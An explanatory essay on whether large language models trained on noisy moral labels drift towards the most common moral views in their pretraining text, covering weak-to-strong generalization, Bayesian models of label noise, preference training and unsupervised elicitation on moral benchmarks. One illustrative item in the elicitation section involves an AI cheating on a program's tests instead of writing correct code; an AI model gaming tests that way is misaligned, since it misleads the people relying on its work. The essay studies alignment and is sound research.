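# Do strong models fall back on the values of their pretraining data when moral labels are weak?

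## What does it mean for a model to fall back on its pretraining values?

A capable language model trained on labels from a less reliable source often becomes more accurate than that source, an effect called weak-to-strong generalization. Researchers in AI alignment, who work on making AI systems act as people intend, study it because people increasingly have to supervise models whose work they cannot fully check. When the labels concern right and wrong, however, they may do little more than direct the model to moral questions in general, and the model may then answer with the positions most common in the text it was first trained on. On a test that rewards common positions, this would look the same as better judgement.

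Suppose a company pays one rater to mark several thousand everyday situations as acceptable or wrong. The items resemble samples that *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) prints from two public collections, such as "I fed my neighbor's dog the expired meat" or the claim that it is polite to quit a job with no notice. The rater mislabels some items by accident. The rater also has the unusual view that employees owe an employer nothing beyond their paid hours, and so marks quitting without notice as acceptable. Only a few dozen items involve employment. Engineers train a large model on these labels and test it on new situations. The model makes fewer slips than the rater, and it labels quitting without notice as wrong. Both changes would count as improvements against an answer key compiled from ordinary people's verdicts, but the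 second is a loss if the company wanted the rater's view of employment.

### How a model comes to have values to fall back on

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next piece of text in an enormous corpus, much of it from the web. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. To predict what people write about lying, debts or neighbours, it needs some representation of what they call rude, unfair or cruel. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples for a particular purpose. Post-training is all the training after pretraining, and it turns a base model into a chat assistant. It consists mainly of fine-tuning on example answers and optimization on comparisons between better and worse answers.

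Many researchers think post-training adds few new concepts. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretrained models already represent concepts such as truthfulness and helpfulness, so later training only has to bring them into use. If so, even a few poor labels can be quite effective, and pretraining determines much of the model's resulting behavior.

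### The weak-to-strong set-up

The idea goes back to Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study from OpenAI. They wanted to know how humans could supervise models more capable than themselves, and replaced the human with a small model. For each task they trained three models:

1. The weak supervisor is a small pretrained model, fine-tuned on correct labels for half of the data. Its predictions on the other half become the weak labels.
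2. The strong student is a much larger base model, fine-tuned on those weak labels.
3. The ceiling is the same large model, fine-tuned on correct labels instead.

They summarized the outcome as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 70 percent of test items right, the student 79 and the ceiling 85. The student has gained 9 points out of a possible 15, so PGR is 0.6. A student that matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling scores 1.

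On 22 language datasets, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot answers a human rater preferred, PGR was usually only around 10 percent. Burns and colleagues also tried a confidence loss, which trains the student on a blend of the weak label and its own current prediction, with the prediction given up to three quarters of the weight in the largest students. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80. The confidence loss is a sensible way to let a strong student override a weak supervisor's errors on science questions, but on moral questions it rewards the student for keeping whatever answer it already leaned towards.

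Four of the 22 datasets came from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgements, and covered justice, duties, virtues and overall welfare. But the published plots replace the dataset names with numbers in random order, so readers cannot tell which results are from the moral tasks.

The team's explanation was elicitation, meaning that the supervisor only indicates which of the student's existing abilities to use, rather than teaching it the task. They also identified a problem they called pretraining leakage. The pretraining corpus contains human answers to many of the test tasks, at least indirectly, so good performance may have been artificially easy to elicit. This problem is worse for moral tasks, because the leaked answers carry the opinions of the people who wrote them. The alignment plan they sketch assumes that nobody needs to solve "hard philosophical questions of human values" first, so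 it would be unfair to read their results as a claim about values.

Later work ties the student's gain to pretraining. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 154 snapshots of one open model and 317 of another, saved during pretraining, and trained a simple classifier on top of each, using labels from a smaller model of the same family. The tasks were to judge which responses were more harmless or more helpful. Students built on early snapshots failed to beat their supervisor, while those built on later ones did beat it until their accuracy levelled off, which Yao and colleagues attribute to noise in the labels. So the student acquires whatever lets it beat its supervisor during pretraining, but the experiment doesn't show whether that is better judgement or a popular opinion.

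### Random and systematic error

How much a student can improve on its supervisor depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. Random errors, such as the rater's finger slipping on the dog item and then on an unrelated one, have no pattern for the student to learn. But the student could learn a systematic error, such as the rater's leniency about quitting, because it follows a pattern.

Burns and colleagues compared label errors that the student could reproduce with random errors, keeping label accuracy equal. They trained linear classifiers on a mid-sized model's internal activations on science questions. In one version, the supervisor used a subset of the student's features, so the student could reproduce its mistakes, and the student was barely more accurate than the supervisor. In the other version, they flipped correct labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as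 the supervisor's, and the student was far more accurate than its labels.

Whether an error is learnable depends on the student as well as the supervisor. Li and Cai (2026) prove this for a simplified class of linear learners in *Accuracy Is Not Value*. In one of their constructions, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student ends with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other. The student's error is lower when it cannot represent the largest component of the supervisors' error, because it filters that component out.

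Moral labels suffer from both kinds of error. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured random error directly in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. They asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeated some pairs over ten sessions in two weeks. Participants went against their own usual answer roughly 10 to 18 percent of the time on controversial pairs, but at most 1 percent of the time on uncontroversial pairs in the larger of the two studies. Random error is therefore concentrated in the contested cases, where labels are most needed to tell one set of values from another.

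Systematic error is harder to define, because moral questions have no agreed set of correct answers. Unlike a label on an arithmetic problem, a moral label is wrong only relative to a value that somebody intended the model to learn, and people intend different ones. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators read the same 100 everyday dilemmas with the consequences spelled out. Each pair of annotators preferred the same action only 65 to 69 percent of the time, though they agreed almost perfectly about what would be best for the person described.

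People can also agree on a verdict but disagree about the reasons for it. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026), three people judged each of 500 items drawn from ETHICS. Agreement on the verdicts was about 88 percent. When the same people picked the moral principles behind a verdict of wrongdoing in the everyday cases, their selections overlapped by only 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. The study rightly uses the majority verdict as "a pragmatic comparison point, not as moral ground truth".

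Pooling raters makes the distinction even harder to draw. If items are assigned at random to ten people with steady but different views, a student model that isn't told who labelled each item can't predict much of their disagreement. It may then learn the view most common among the ten. That would make it more conventional than many of its raters even if pretraining had no influence, and a careless experimenter could mistake this for fallback.

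### Salience, fallback and disputed items

Salience is how readily a pretrained model uses a concept when it has little or no indication of which concept is wanted. A model can have a concept that isn't salient. Wen and colleagues built a task in which the better of two poems was, arbitrarily, always the one that mentioned the sun. Their method, which has a base model label a dataset using only its own predictions, did no better than guessing on this task. Such a model can easily recognize the word "sun", but nothing in the request to pick the better poem suggests looking for it. Burns and colleagues list a good definition of salience among their open questions, and researchers still mostly infer it from a model's behaviour.

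A model falls back when it answers using the most salient concept from pretraining because the labels do not settle which concept is wanted. The pretraining prior is the relative weight a base model gives to possible answers or concepts before it sees any labels for the task. Fallback happens when the labels are too weak to shift that weight much, and Bayesian reasoning can make this claim precise.

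Web-majority values are the moral positions most often expressed in pretraining text. They may differ from what most people believe, since some groups write far more online than others. Disputed items are test cases where the intended value and the web-majority value give different answers. In the invented case, quitting without notice is a disputed item and feeding the dog expired meat is not. Only disputed items can show which value a student has learned, because both values lead to the same verdict on the rest.

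### The thesis in four links

The claim that strong students fall back on pretraining values combines four claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

1. *Weak labels leave the target open.* After training, at least two moral concepts still fit the labels about equally well. This fails if the labels are plentiful and varied enough for random slips to average out. The student then learns what the rater meant and beats the rater honestly.

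2. *The student fills the gap with its most salient moral concept.* It might instead latch onto something that is not moral at all, such as the length of the text. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found that most methods for drawing answers from a base model sorted political statements by their leaning even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy. Those methods used no correct labels for the task, though, and noisy labels still carry some information.

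3. *That concept reflects what is common in the corpus.* Frequency is the obvious source of salience but perhaps not the only one. A position that a minority states clearly and consistently could be easier for a model to represent than one that the majority states in a muddle.

4. *The measured gain is therefore partly agreement with the web majority.* This requires a test with enough disputed items and an answer key that sides with the majority on them.

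The last link could matter a lot, because a small share of disputed items can reverse the result. In the earlier example, the rater scores 70 percent and the student 79. Suppose 6 of every 100 test items are disputed (all these figures are invented) and the answer key follows the web majority on them. The rater applies the intended value to all six and is marked wrong, while the student falls back on the majority's value and is marked right. If the same answers are marked by the intended value, the rater scores 76 and the student 73, so the student's nine-point lead becomes a three-point deficit.

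There is evidence for parts of the chain, often from related settings. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared ten language models with tens of thousands of human verdicts on 1,618 real dilemmas from an online advice forum. The models matched people well where people agreed. Where people were split, even the best models frequently gave one dominant verdict, usually that the behaviour was acceptable. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6 percent of all the values in their justifications, while the ten most common human values made up 35.2 percent of those in the human justifications. The thesis predicts this kind of narrowing. But the models were prompted, not fine-tuned on weak labels, and several were commercial chat assistants, whose post-training may have produced the pattern. No published experiment appears to have tested all four links together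 on noisy moral labels.

### Two things that look like fallback

One is copying the supervisor. A student that fits its labels perfectly reproduces every error in them, and its PGR is zero. Burns and colleagues found that students often agreed with their supervisor more than the supervisor's accuracy would warrant, so they must have absorbed some of its mistakes. In the theoretical analysis in *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025), the student's performance also approaches the supervisor's unless something constrains the training. On a disputed item where the rater applied the intended value, a student that copies gives the rater's answer, while a student that falls back gives the conventional one.

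That test works for a human rater with unusual views. It works less well when the supervisor is a small language model, as in the original experiments, where every model had the same pretraining dataset. Such a supervisor may itself lean towards the majority values of web text when it is unsure. A student that gives a conventional verdict could then be copying its supervisor or falling back on its own pretraining values, and the verdict alone would not show which.

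The other is losing earlier fine-tuning. Suppose the student is a chat assistant whose developers trained it to avoid taking sides on abortion. Fine-tuning it on sloppy labels for another task might undo that training, and the base model's opinions would resurface. This looks like fallback because pretraining values reappear, but the cause is damage to something the model had already learned, which could happen even if the new labels were perfectly clear about their own task. Burns and colleagues avoided this confusion by using base models, which have no post-training to lose, as students.

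## Why would noisy labels leave a student close to its pretraining?

Bayes' rule gives the simplest explanation of why a student would fall back on its pretraining. If the pretrained model starts with odds on which moral concept the labels reflect, each label shifts those odds, and noisier labels shift them less.

### Two concepts and one noisy rater

In this example, A is the conventional morality of web text, and B is the morality of the rater who thinks employees owe nothing beyond their paid hours. The company wants the student to learn B. The rater applies B but accidentally reverses a share e of the labels.

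Only disputed items help the student choose between A and B. On these, a label that agrees with B has probability 1 − e if B is the concept behind the labels, and only e if A is. Such a label multiplies the odds for B by (1 − e)/e, and a slip divides them by the same amount. A share 1 − e of the disputed labels agree with B and a share e do not, so each disputed label adds on average

(1 − e) ln((1 − e)/e) − e ln((1 − e)/e) = (1 − 2e) ln((1 − e)/e)

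to the log odds for B. Now suppose that the student starts with odds of 1000 to 1 for A, and that A and B differ on 20 percent of items. To bring the odds level, the labels must supply ln 1000, or about 6.9.

| Error rate e | Log odds per disputed label | Disputed labels to reach even odds | Labels in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 4 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 8 | 42 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 20 | 100 |
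| 0.4 | 0.081 | 85 | 430 |
| 0.45 | 0.020 | 344 | 1,720 |
| 0.5 | 0 | no number suffices | no number suffices |

Random noise increases the number of labels needed to overcome the student's prior, though it does not itself favour A. A slip on a disputed item pushes the student towards A, but correct labels outnumber slips as long as e is below 0.5, so enough labels will always overcome the prior. At e = 0.5 the labels are random, and the student stays, on average, where pretraining left it. Near that point, the evidence per label is proportional to the square of the rater's margin over chance, so raising e from 0.4 to 0.45 halves the margin and quadruples the number of labels needed.

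A stronger prior raises the number of labels needed slowly, because only its logarithm enters the sum. A prior of a million to one would double every number of labels in the table.

Given these figures, ordinary carelessness in labeling seems a poor explanation for fallback. Error rates on the controversial pairs in the kidney-allocation study were 10 to 18 percent. At those rates, the student reaches even odds after 20 to 36 labels, and real datasets have thousands.

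The error rate that matters is the rate on disputed items, which can be much higher than the overall rate. Suppose 10 percent of all labels are wrong and every error falls on the 20 percent of items that are disputed. Half of the disputed labels are then wrong, so the dataset carries no information about whether the rater meant A or B, even though 90 percent of its labels are correct.

Disputed items may also be rare. If only 36 of several thousand items concern employment, labels from a rater who errs on 10 percent of them are still more than enough to move the student to B. With a 40 percent error rate, the labels multiply the odds for B by only about 19, so the student's odds are still 54 to 1 for A.

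Individual runs can also differ widely from the average by chance. At e = 0.4, a student that has seen 85 disputed labels is at even odds on average, but in roughly one run in six it will still favour A by about 40 to 1 or more. Two students trained on equally noisy labels from the same rater could therefore end up with different moralities.

The calculation assumes that the student's estimate of the label error rate is correct. If the estimate is too high, the student will stay close to its prior for longer. With a true error rate of 0.1 and an estimate of 0.45, it needs about 215 labels to reach even odds, instead of 20.

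### The same update in preference training

The same reasoning applies when the labels are comparisons between answers. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. They then train the language model to produce answers with high reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the old model. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's probability distribution over answers is from the old model's.

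Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the model that does best on this objective is

new(x) = old(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where x is a text, r(x) its reward, and Z a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the old model as the prior and the exponential term as the evidence. The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates it. The training objective equals a constant minus β times the divergence between the trained model and the distribution above, so it is highest when the two coincide. When β is very small, the new model puts nearly all its probability on the answer with the highest reward. When β is very large, it hardly changes.

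If two texts have equal reward, the formula leaves their relative probability unchanged. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never swear. The ideal update gives every text that contains a curse a probability of zero and keeps all the others in their old proportions. The system's opinions on quitting without notice would not change, because the reward doesn't depend on them. However, developers have often already fine-tuned the "old model" on example answers, so the prior at this stage may not be the pretraining prior.

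Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, work out the case of two possible answers. When β is 1, the trained model's odds are the old model's odds multiplied by the odds that the reward model implies. Suppose the old model favours the conventional answer by 4 to 1, and raters prefer the intended answer 90 percent of the time. The reward model then implies odds of 9 to 1 for the intended answer. Dividing by 4 gives 9 to 4, so the trained model gives the intended answer 69 percent of the time.

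If 30 percent of the comparisons are reversed at random, the share that favours the intended answer falls from 90 percent to 66 percent (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1). The implied odds fall to about 1.9 to 1, and after division by 4 the trained model gives the intended answer only 33 percent of the time. Most of its answers are now the conventional one, even though every comparison was equally likely to be reversed.

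In this example, collecting more comparisons doesn't weaken the prior. The reward model converges on a preference of 66 percent, and further comparisons with the same flip rate only make that figure more precise. The prior keeps its full weight because β is fixed. In the two-concept model, by contrast, every label adds evidence, so the prior's influence eventually fades. Preference training is therefore a more plausible cause of lasting fallback than plain labelling.

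The noise doesn't have to be extreme. In the example, the intended answer drops below half once more than 12.5 percent of comparisons are reversed. Korbak and colleagues cite two well-known preference datasets in which raters agreed 68 and 72 percent of the time. If the raters really held the same views and disagreed only because of independent mistakes, each would be wrong about 20 percent of the time in the first dataset and 17 percent in the second. Some of the disagreement surely reflects real differences of opinion, so these rates are upper estimates of how often raters make careless mistakes.

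The result in this example depends heavily on β, however. With the same noisy comparisons, the intended answer gets 49 percent at β = 0.5 and more than 99 percent at β = 0.1. A small β nearly removes the prior's influence, but also turns a 66 percent preference into near certainty. Xiao and colleagues ran experiments at all three values, so none of them is unreasonable.

They also measured how lopsided the old model's preferences are in practice by sampling pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B, an open model. Its relative preference within a pair was very often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. A 4 to 1 prior is mild by comparison. But they suspect that much of the imbalance comes from differences in length, since every extra word lowers a text's probability. A strong prior for an answer's wording therefore doesn't necessarily mean a strong prior for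 the moral view it expresses.

Developers can correct for random flips if they have a good estimate of the flip rate. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, do this for direct preference optimization (DPO), which aims at the same target but trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their loss scores each comparison as labelled, subtracts a weighted score for the reversed comparison, and rescales the result. On average it equals the loss on clean data. For a simplified class of models, they prove that the remaining error is at most of order

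(1/(1 − 2ε)) × √(d/n),

where ε is the flip rate, d the number of parameters and n the number of comparisons. Keeping this bound constant at a flip rate of 40 percent takes 25 times as many comparisons as clean data would, which is the same square law as in the two-concept model.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also tests the theory in an experiment where random noise changed 33.6 percent of 300,000 preference labels. The predicted scaling trend still appeared, with a slightly looser fit. The paper explains that more samples are needed for the noise to average out.

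In the worked example, a perfect correction would restore the fitted preference to 90 percent but the intended answer to only 69 percent. Xiao and colleagues stress that the old model still influences the result even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. Noise and the prior are therefore separate problems, and better labels solve only the noise.

### A textbook with typos

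A strong student often doesn't learn the rater's slips. Demski (2025), in an essay that shares the title *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* with the OpenAI study, explains this by comparing the student to someone learning from a textbook full of typos. The reader considers only grammatical sentences, and most typos are ungrammatical, so none of the reader's hypotheses predict them. The reader treats them as unexplained error and learns roughly what a corrected edition would have taught. Likewise, in the two-concept model, neither A nor B can predict the rater's slips.

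The analogy also extends to fallback. A reader who knows the subject from other books may mistake a claim that contradicts all of them for a misprint, even though the author meant it. The rater's view of quitting without notice is that kind of claim. A student pretrained on the web can reasonably treat the labels that express this view as mistakes if they are few and the rest of the dataset has obvious careless errors.

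Demski questions the analogy because a reader who can't predict individual typos could still learn how frequent they are, and might then reproduce errors at the same rate. This is less of a problem for labelling tasks if the experimenter scores only the student's most probable label. A student that has learned the rater's error rate of 10 percent gives the right label a probability of 90 percent, so its most probable label is correct every time.

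The essay's main concern is the opposite of fallback. Given unlimited labels, a strong enough student should end up imitating the supervisor, including its systematic errors. Demski's remedy is a soft update, which uses what Demski calls virtual evidence. An ordinary Bayesian update on a statement makes it certain, while a soft update only shifts its odds. For instance, doubling odds of 2 to 1 gives 4 to 1, which raises the probability from two thirds to four fifths.

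Softening the updates alone would only slow the imitation, because enough soft updates still add up. Demski therefore proposes limiting the supervisor's total influence, so that each further label counts for sharply less. The limit would reflect how much the supervisor's judgement is worth overall. Demski admits that the formal details are unfinished, including how to measure influence.

On disputed items, this remedy's limit on the labels' influence protects the student from the rater's mistakes, but it also prevents the student from learning the rater's unusual but intended view. Suppose the limit allows all the labels together to multiply the odds for B by at most 100. A student that starts at 1000 to 1 for A will still favor A by at least 10 to 1, however many labels the rater supplies. Anyone who uses such a limit for moral labels needs to know how strong the student's prior is on the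 disputed questions, or the limit itself will make the student fall back on its pretraining.

### When pretraining points in the wrong direction

The Bayesian model takes the prior odds as given. Yao and colleagues, who ran the experiment on pretraining snapshots, explain a student's head start with a geometric model. Each input is a long list of random numbers, and the inputs vary most along one direction, v, which stands for the dominant concept a model extracts in pretraining. The correct labels depend on a target direction, v*. The alignment coefficient ρ is the absolute value of the inner product of v and v*. It is 1 when the two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular.

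The weak supervisor labels the data using a direction that correlates with v* but differs from it. Its error is therefore systematic, unlike the random flips considered so far. Pretraining in this model finds the direction of greatest variance, which recovers v up to its sign. The student first picks whichever of +v and −v fits the weak labels better, then takes many small steps to fit them more closely.

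Without pretraining, the student starts almost perpendicular to the target and fails to learn it even from correct labels. With a good enough start, its expected squared distance from the target after T steps is at most

sᵀ × D₀ + (1 − sᵀ) × D∞,

plus a remainder that vanishes as the number of dimensions grows. Here s is slightly below 1, D₀ reflects the starting position, and D∞ is a smaller error floor. As T grows, weight moves from D₀ to D∞, which produces an early gain followed by saturation. The floor has one term that depends on the step size and another that grows with the square of the supervisor's systematic bias. Zero-mean noise adds nothing to that second term, because the definition of bias uses averages over the whole population.

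Yao and colleagues tested the model on synthetic data with 200 dimensions and a supervisor whose correlation with the target was 0.5. When they varied ρ from 0 to 1, the student beat its supervisor only above a threshold. They also started students at correlations of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 with the target. The student at 0.1 never overtook the supervisor. Those at 0.7 and 0.9 improved quickly, levelled off, and then slowly declined towards the supervisor's level with further training. But a student at 0.7 is closer to the target than a supervisor at 0.5 even before training, so much of the student's advantage in those runs came from its starting point.

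The snapshots of real models came from Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B. Their supervisors were one-billion-parameter models from the same families, which provided 4,000 weakly labeled examples per task. For Pythia, weak-to-strong generalization essentially failed over about the first 15 snapshots. For each snapshot, Yao and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that tests whether the correct labels can be read off the model's internal activations. Over the first 50 snapshots, probe accuracy explained 44 to 90 percent of the variation in the students' accuracy. It predicted that accuracy better than the model's ordinary evaluation loss did in three of the four combinations of model and task, and about equally well in the fourth.

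This is good evidence that a student needs a usable representation of the target before weak labels can help it. It is weaker evidence about fallback, because a probe trained on correct labels shows that a concept is present in the model but not that it is salient.

Yao and colleagues don't test what happens if the dominant moral direction in pretraining is not the intended one, so what follows is an inference from their model. They call v* the ground truth, but it could be any standard that an experimenter scores against. If the answer key and v both follow web-majority values, ρ is close to 1 and the student should beat its supervisor comfortably.

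If we instead score the same student by the intended value, and that value has a correlation of only 0.4 with v and 0.5 with the supervisor, the student starts out further from the intended value than the supervisor is. A short period of training would leave the student near v, where it looks improved when scored by v but worse when scored by the intended value. Longer training, if it moved the student at all, would move it towards the supervisor. Stopping early is the usual advice because it protects the student from the supervisor's errors, but in this case it would keep the student close to the wrong values.

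The inference depends on the geometric model, which has a single dominant direction, v, so the labels can only determine whether the student starts from v or its opposite. A large language model presumably represents many moral concepts, and even poor labels might be enough to identify a better starting point among them.

### How Bayesian is gradient descent?

Real students learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error on small batches of examples. This procedure doesn't calculate probabilities, but *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) tested how closely its results match Bayes' rule. They trained between 10,000 and a million small networks per experiment, on data such as handwritten digits and film reviews, and counted how often training arrived at each possible labelling of a test set. These frequencies matched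 the estimated Bayesian probabilities very closely, with smaller differences that depended on settings such as the batch size and the optimizer.

That supports the general idea, but in conditions far from noisy fine-tuning. The prior in those experiments came from random initial weights, not from pretraining. The labels contained no noise, and training stopped once the network fitted all of them. If the labels were noisy, a network that fitted all of them would also fit the mistakes. A Bayesian student would learn nothing from entirely random labels, but Mingard and colleagues note that large networks can memorize images labeled that way.

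How much of the prior a student keeps also depends on the training settings. According to *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017), gradient descent with a constant step size first moves towards an optimum and then bounces around it. The bouncing approximates Bayesian inference if the step size and batch size are suitable, but developers normally choose these settings for accuracy and speed. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty in practice often changes little compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance. In that case the length of training largely replaces β, and two teams with identical labels could train students that keep different amounts of the prior just by stopping at different times.

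*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) also points out that a trained model can make nearly Bayesian predictions in controlled tasks even if its training wasn't a Bayesian update over its weights. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reliably produce such a model either. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026), a model fine-tuned on the true answers to a flight-recommendation task behaved less like a Bayesian reasoner than a model fine-tuned on the outputs of an optimal one, which came close to Bayesian behaviour.

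Some departures from Bayes' rule may strengthen the influence of pretraining. DPO widens the gap between preferred and rejected answers but doesn't control where the rest of the probability goes. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports runs on a small Pythia model in which the preferred and rejected answers both became less likely while the gap between them grew. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls the underlying mechanism the squeezing effect, in which probability moves towards outputs that were already likely, especially when the rejected answer was already improbable. Under the Bayesian formula, answers with equal reward would have kept the same probabilities relative to one another. However, these results are about particular texts, and a text can be likely because it is short or bland rather than because it expresses a common moral position.

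## How much moral judgement can be drawn from a base model with no labels?

If noisy labels leave a student close to its pretraining, then with no labels its verdicts must come from pretraining alone. Researchers can test this case with Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). Wen and colleagues, who developed the method, describe it as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization that ignores the weak supervisor. A person still writes the prompt and chooses the items, but the base model supplies every verdict.

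### How Internal Coherence Maximization works

ICM looks for a set of labels that the base model can easily predict from one another. Labels that follow a single concept, such as mathematical correctness, help the model guess the remaining ones, and arbitrary labels don't. Each candidate set D of labelled examples gets the score

U(D) = α × Σ ln P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − I(D),

where xᵢ is an item and yᵢ its label. To calculate each probability, the model reads the other labelled examples in its prompt and then predicts the label of this one. I(D) counts pairs of labels that contradict each other. The weight α starts at 50.

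Trying every possible labelling would take far too long, so the algorithm builds one up gradually:

1. It picks a few examples, typically eight, and labels them at random.
2. It draws another example and gives it the label that the base model considers most probable in light of the other labels.
3. It looks for contradictions. Two different answers to the same sum can't both be correct, for instance. Where it finds a contradiction, it tries the consistent alternatives and keeps the one with the highest score.
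4. It keeps the new label if the total score has risen. If the score has fallen by d, it still keeps the label with probability exp(−d/T). The "temperature" T falls from 10 towards 0.01, so the search accepts setbacks early on and hardly any later. This technique is called simulated annealing.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, sometimes relabelling earlier examples. The researchers then fine-tune the base model on the finished labels.

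Without the contradiction check, the search could make every label predictable by marking everything true. When Wen and colleagues removed the check, the search almost always did this on comparisons between chatbot answers.

They illustrate the score with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests. The best labelling marks honesty and correct code as more harmless. The reverse labelling is also free of contradictions, and a model that took "harmless" to mean "harmful" could predict its labels just as well. The choice between the two depends on what the model learned about the word in pretraining.

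On questions about common misconceptions, fine-tuning on ICM labels gave 90.9 percent accuracy, compared with 92.0 for correct labels. On school maths solutions, the figures were 77.0 and 78.1. On the chatbot comparisons, ICM labels gave 68.0 percent, compared with 65.5 for labels from human raters. But the answer key for those comparisons was the majority verdict of four people, while each human training label came from one person. A model that predicts majority opinion well could therefore score higher without having better judgement than the raters.

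### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues expected ICM to fail on their sun-poem task, where the poem that mentioned the sun always counted as the better one, and it did no better than chance. Their prompt included only the question of which poem was better, so a human reader would presumably have scored at chance too.

The score was near 50 percent because whether a poem mentions the sun has little to do with whether the model considers it good. The score can be much lower for an unusual moral value. The rater who sees nothing wrong with quitting without notice holds the opposite of the conventional view, so a base model that labels by convention would get nearly all the disputed items wrong, rather than half.

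ICM is also unlikely to find the rater's view by chance, because it normally proposes the label to which the model already assigns the highest probability. The random starting labels could provide evidence of the view only if several of them happened to fall on employment items and agree with the rater, and the search can overwrite them later. When Wen and colleagues deliberately made all the starting labels wrong, accuracy on the misconceptions task fell only moderately. This helps when the starting labels are mistakes, but the search would probably also overwrite a handful of sincere, unusual verdicts.

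### Gains from random labels

In the two-concept model, coin-flip labels carry no evidence about what the rater meant. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested such labels in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* by putting a few randomly labelled examples in a base model's prompt. This closed 53 to 93 percent of the gap between accuracy with no examples and accuracy with many correctly labelled ones. On the chatbot comparisons, accuracy with a single randomly labelled example was within one percentage point of accuracy with correctly labelled examples. On the maths task, accuracy levelled off at about 61 percent with random labels and reached about 68 percent with correct ones.

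The examples show the model what kind of question it faces and how to format its answer, and the rest of its performance comes from pretraining. This is good evidence that a model can improve a great deal even when the labels carry no information. However, none of these datasets was specifically about morality, and the model read the random labels in its prompt instead of training on them.

Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. With the published code, label accuracy on the chatbot comparisons rose to about 75 percent, then fell to about 46 percent before the algorithm had labelled 256 examples. They also point out that the contradiction check for the misconceptions task relies on the correct answers, so ICM's result on that task was not label-free. Both problems are reasons for some caution about ICM's exact scores. The broader finding looks more reliable, because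 a simpler method that gives the model its own predictions as examples and enforces consistency recovered 91 to 99 percent of the gain from fine-tuning on correct labels.

Those results come from training sets of about 2,000 examples. With about 30,000 examples, correct labels added roughly 10 points of accuracy, while the label-free methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed. So pretraining supplies a limited amount of moral judgement, and enough good labels can make a student more accurate.

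### Four base models on moral questions

Alizadeh and colleagues applied ICM to moral judgement in four base models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-7B and OLMo2-13B. They began with 2,024 items from Norm Bank, a large collection of crowd judgements about everyday behaviour. When asked directly, Llama-3.1-8B did little better than chance and Llama-3.1-70B got about 75 percent right. With ICM, every model reached at least 81 percent, and the base models did better than their chat versions.

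For three of the four, fine-tuning on ICM labels did slightly better than fine-tuning on human labels. The comparison is less direct than it seems, because the paper describes the human-label models as fine-tuned chat models, while the ICM models started as base models.

They then took 1,024 items from each of four parts of ETHICS. Commonsense items ask whether an everyday action was clearly wrong. Deontology items ask whether an excuse for neglecting a duty is reasonable, and justice items ask the same about a claim to deserve something. Utilitarian items ask which of two situations is more pleasant. ICM raised accuracy on all four, by very different amounts:

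| Type of item | Base model | Simply asked (%) | With ICM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | Llama-3.1-8B | 65 | 86 |
| Commonsense | Mistral-7B | 67 | 96 |
| Deontology and justice | Llama-3.1-8B | about 58 | about 80 |
| Deontology and justice | Llama-3.1-70B | below 80 | 94 |
| Utilitarian | Llama-3.1-8B | 52 | 60 |
| Utilitarian | Mistral-7B | 49 | 60 |
| Utilitarian | Llama-3.1-70B | 76 | 82 |

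A third test combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups, from refugees to tall people, to make 8,094 items. An answer fails if it denies a group a right. About 12 percent of base models' answers and 10 percent of chat models' answers failed, compared with only about 4 percent of ICM labels.

The design of this test favours ICM, though Alizadeh and colleagues treat the result as a reduction in social bias. The correct answer for a given right is the same for all 213 groups, and the base models were already right 88 percent of the time. Any method that makes a model's answers more uniform across groups will therefore correct most of the exceptions, whatever the model understands about rights. If a base model had denied some right to most groups, making its answers more uniform could have spread the error to the others.

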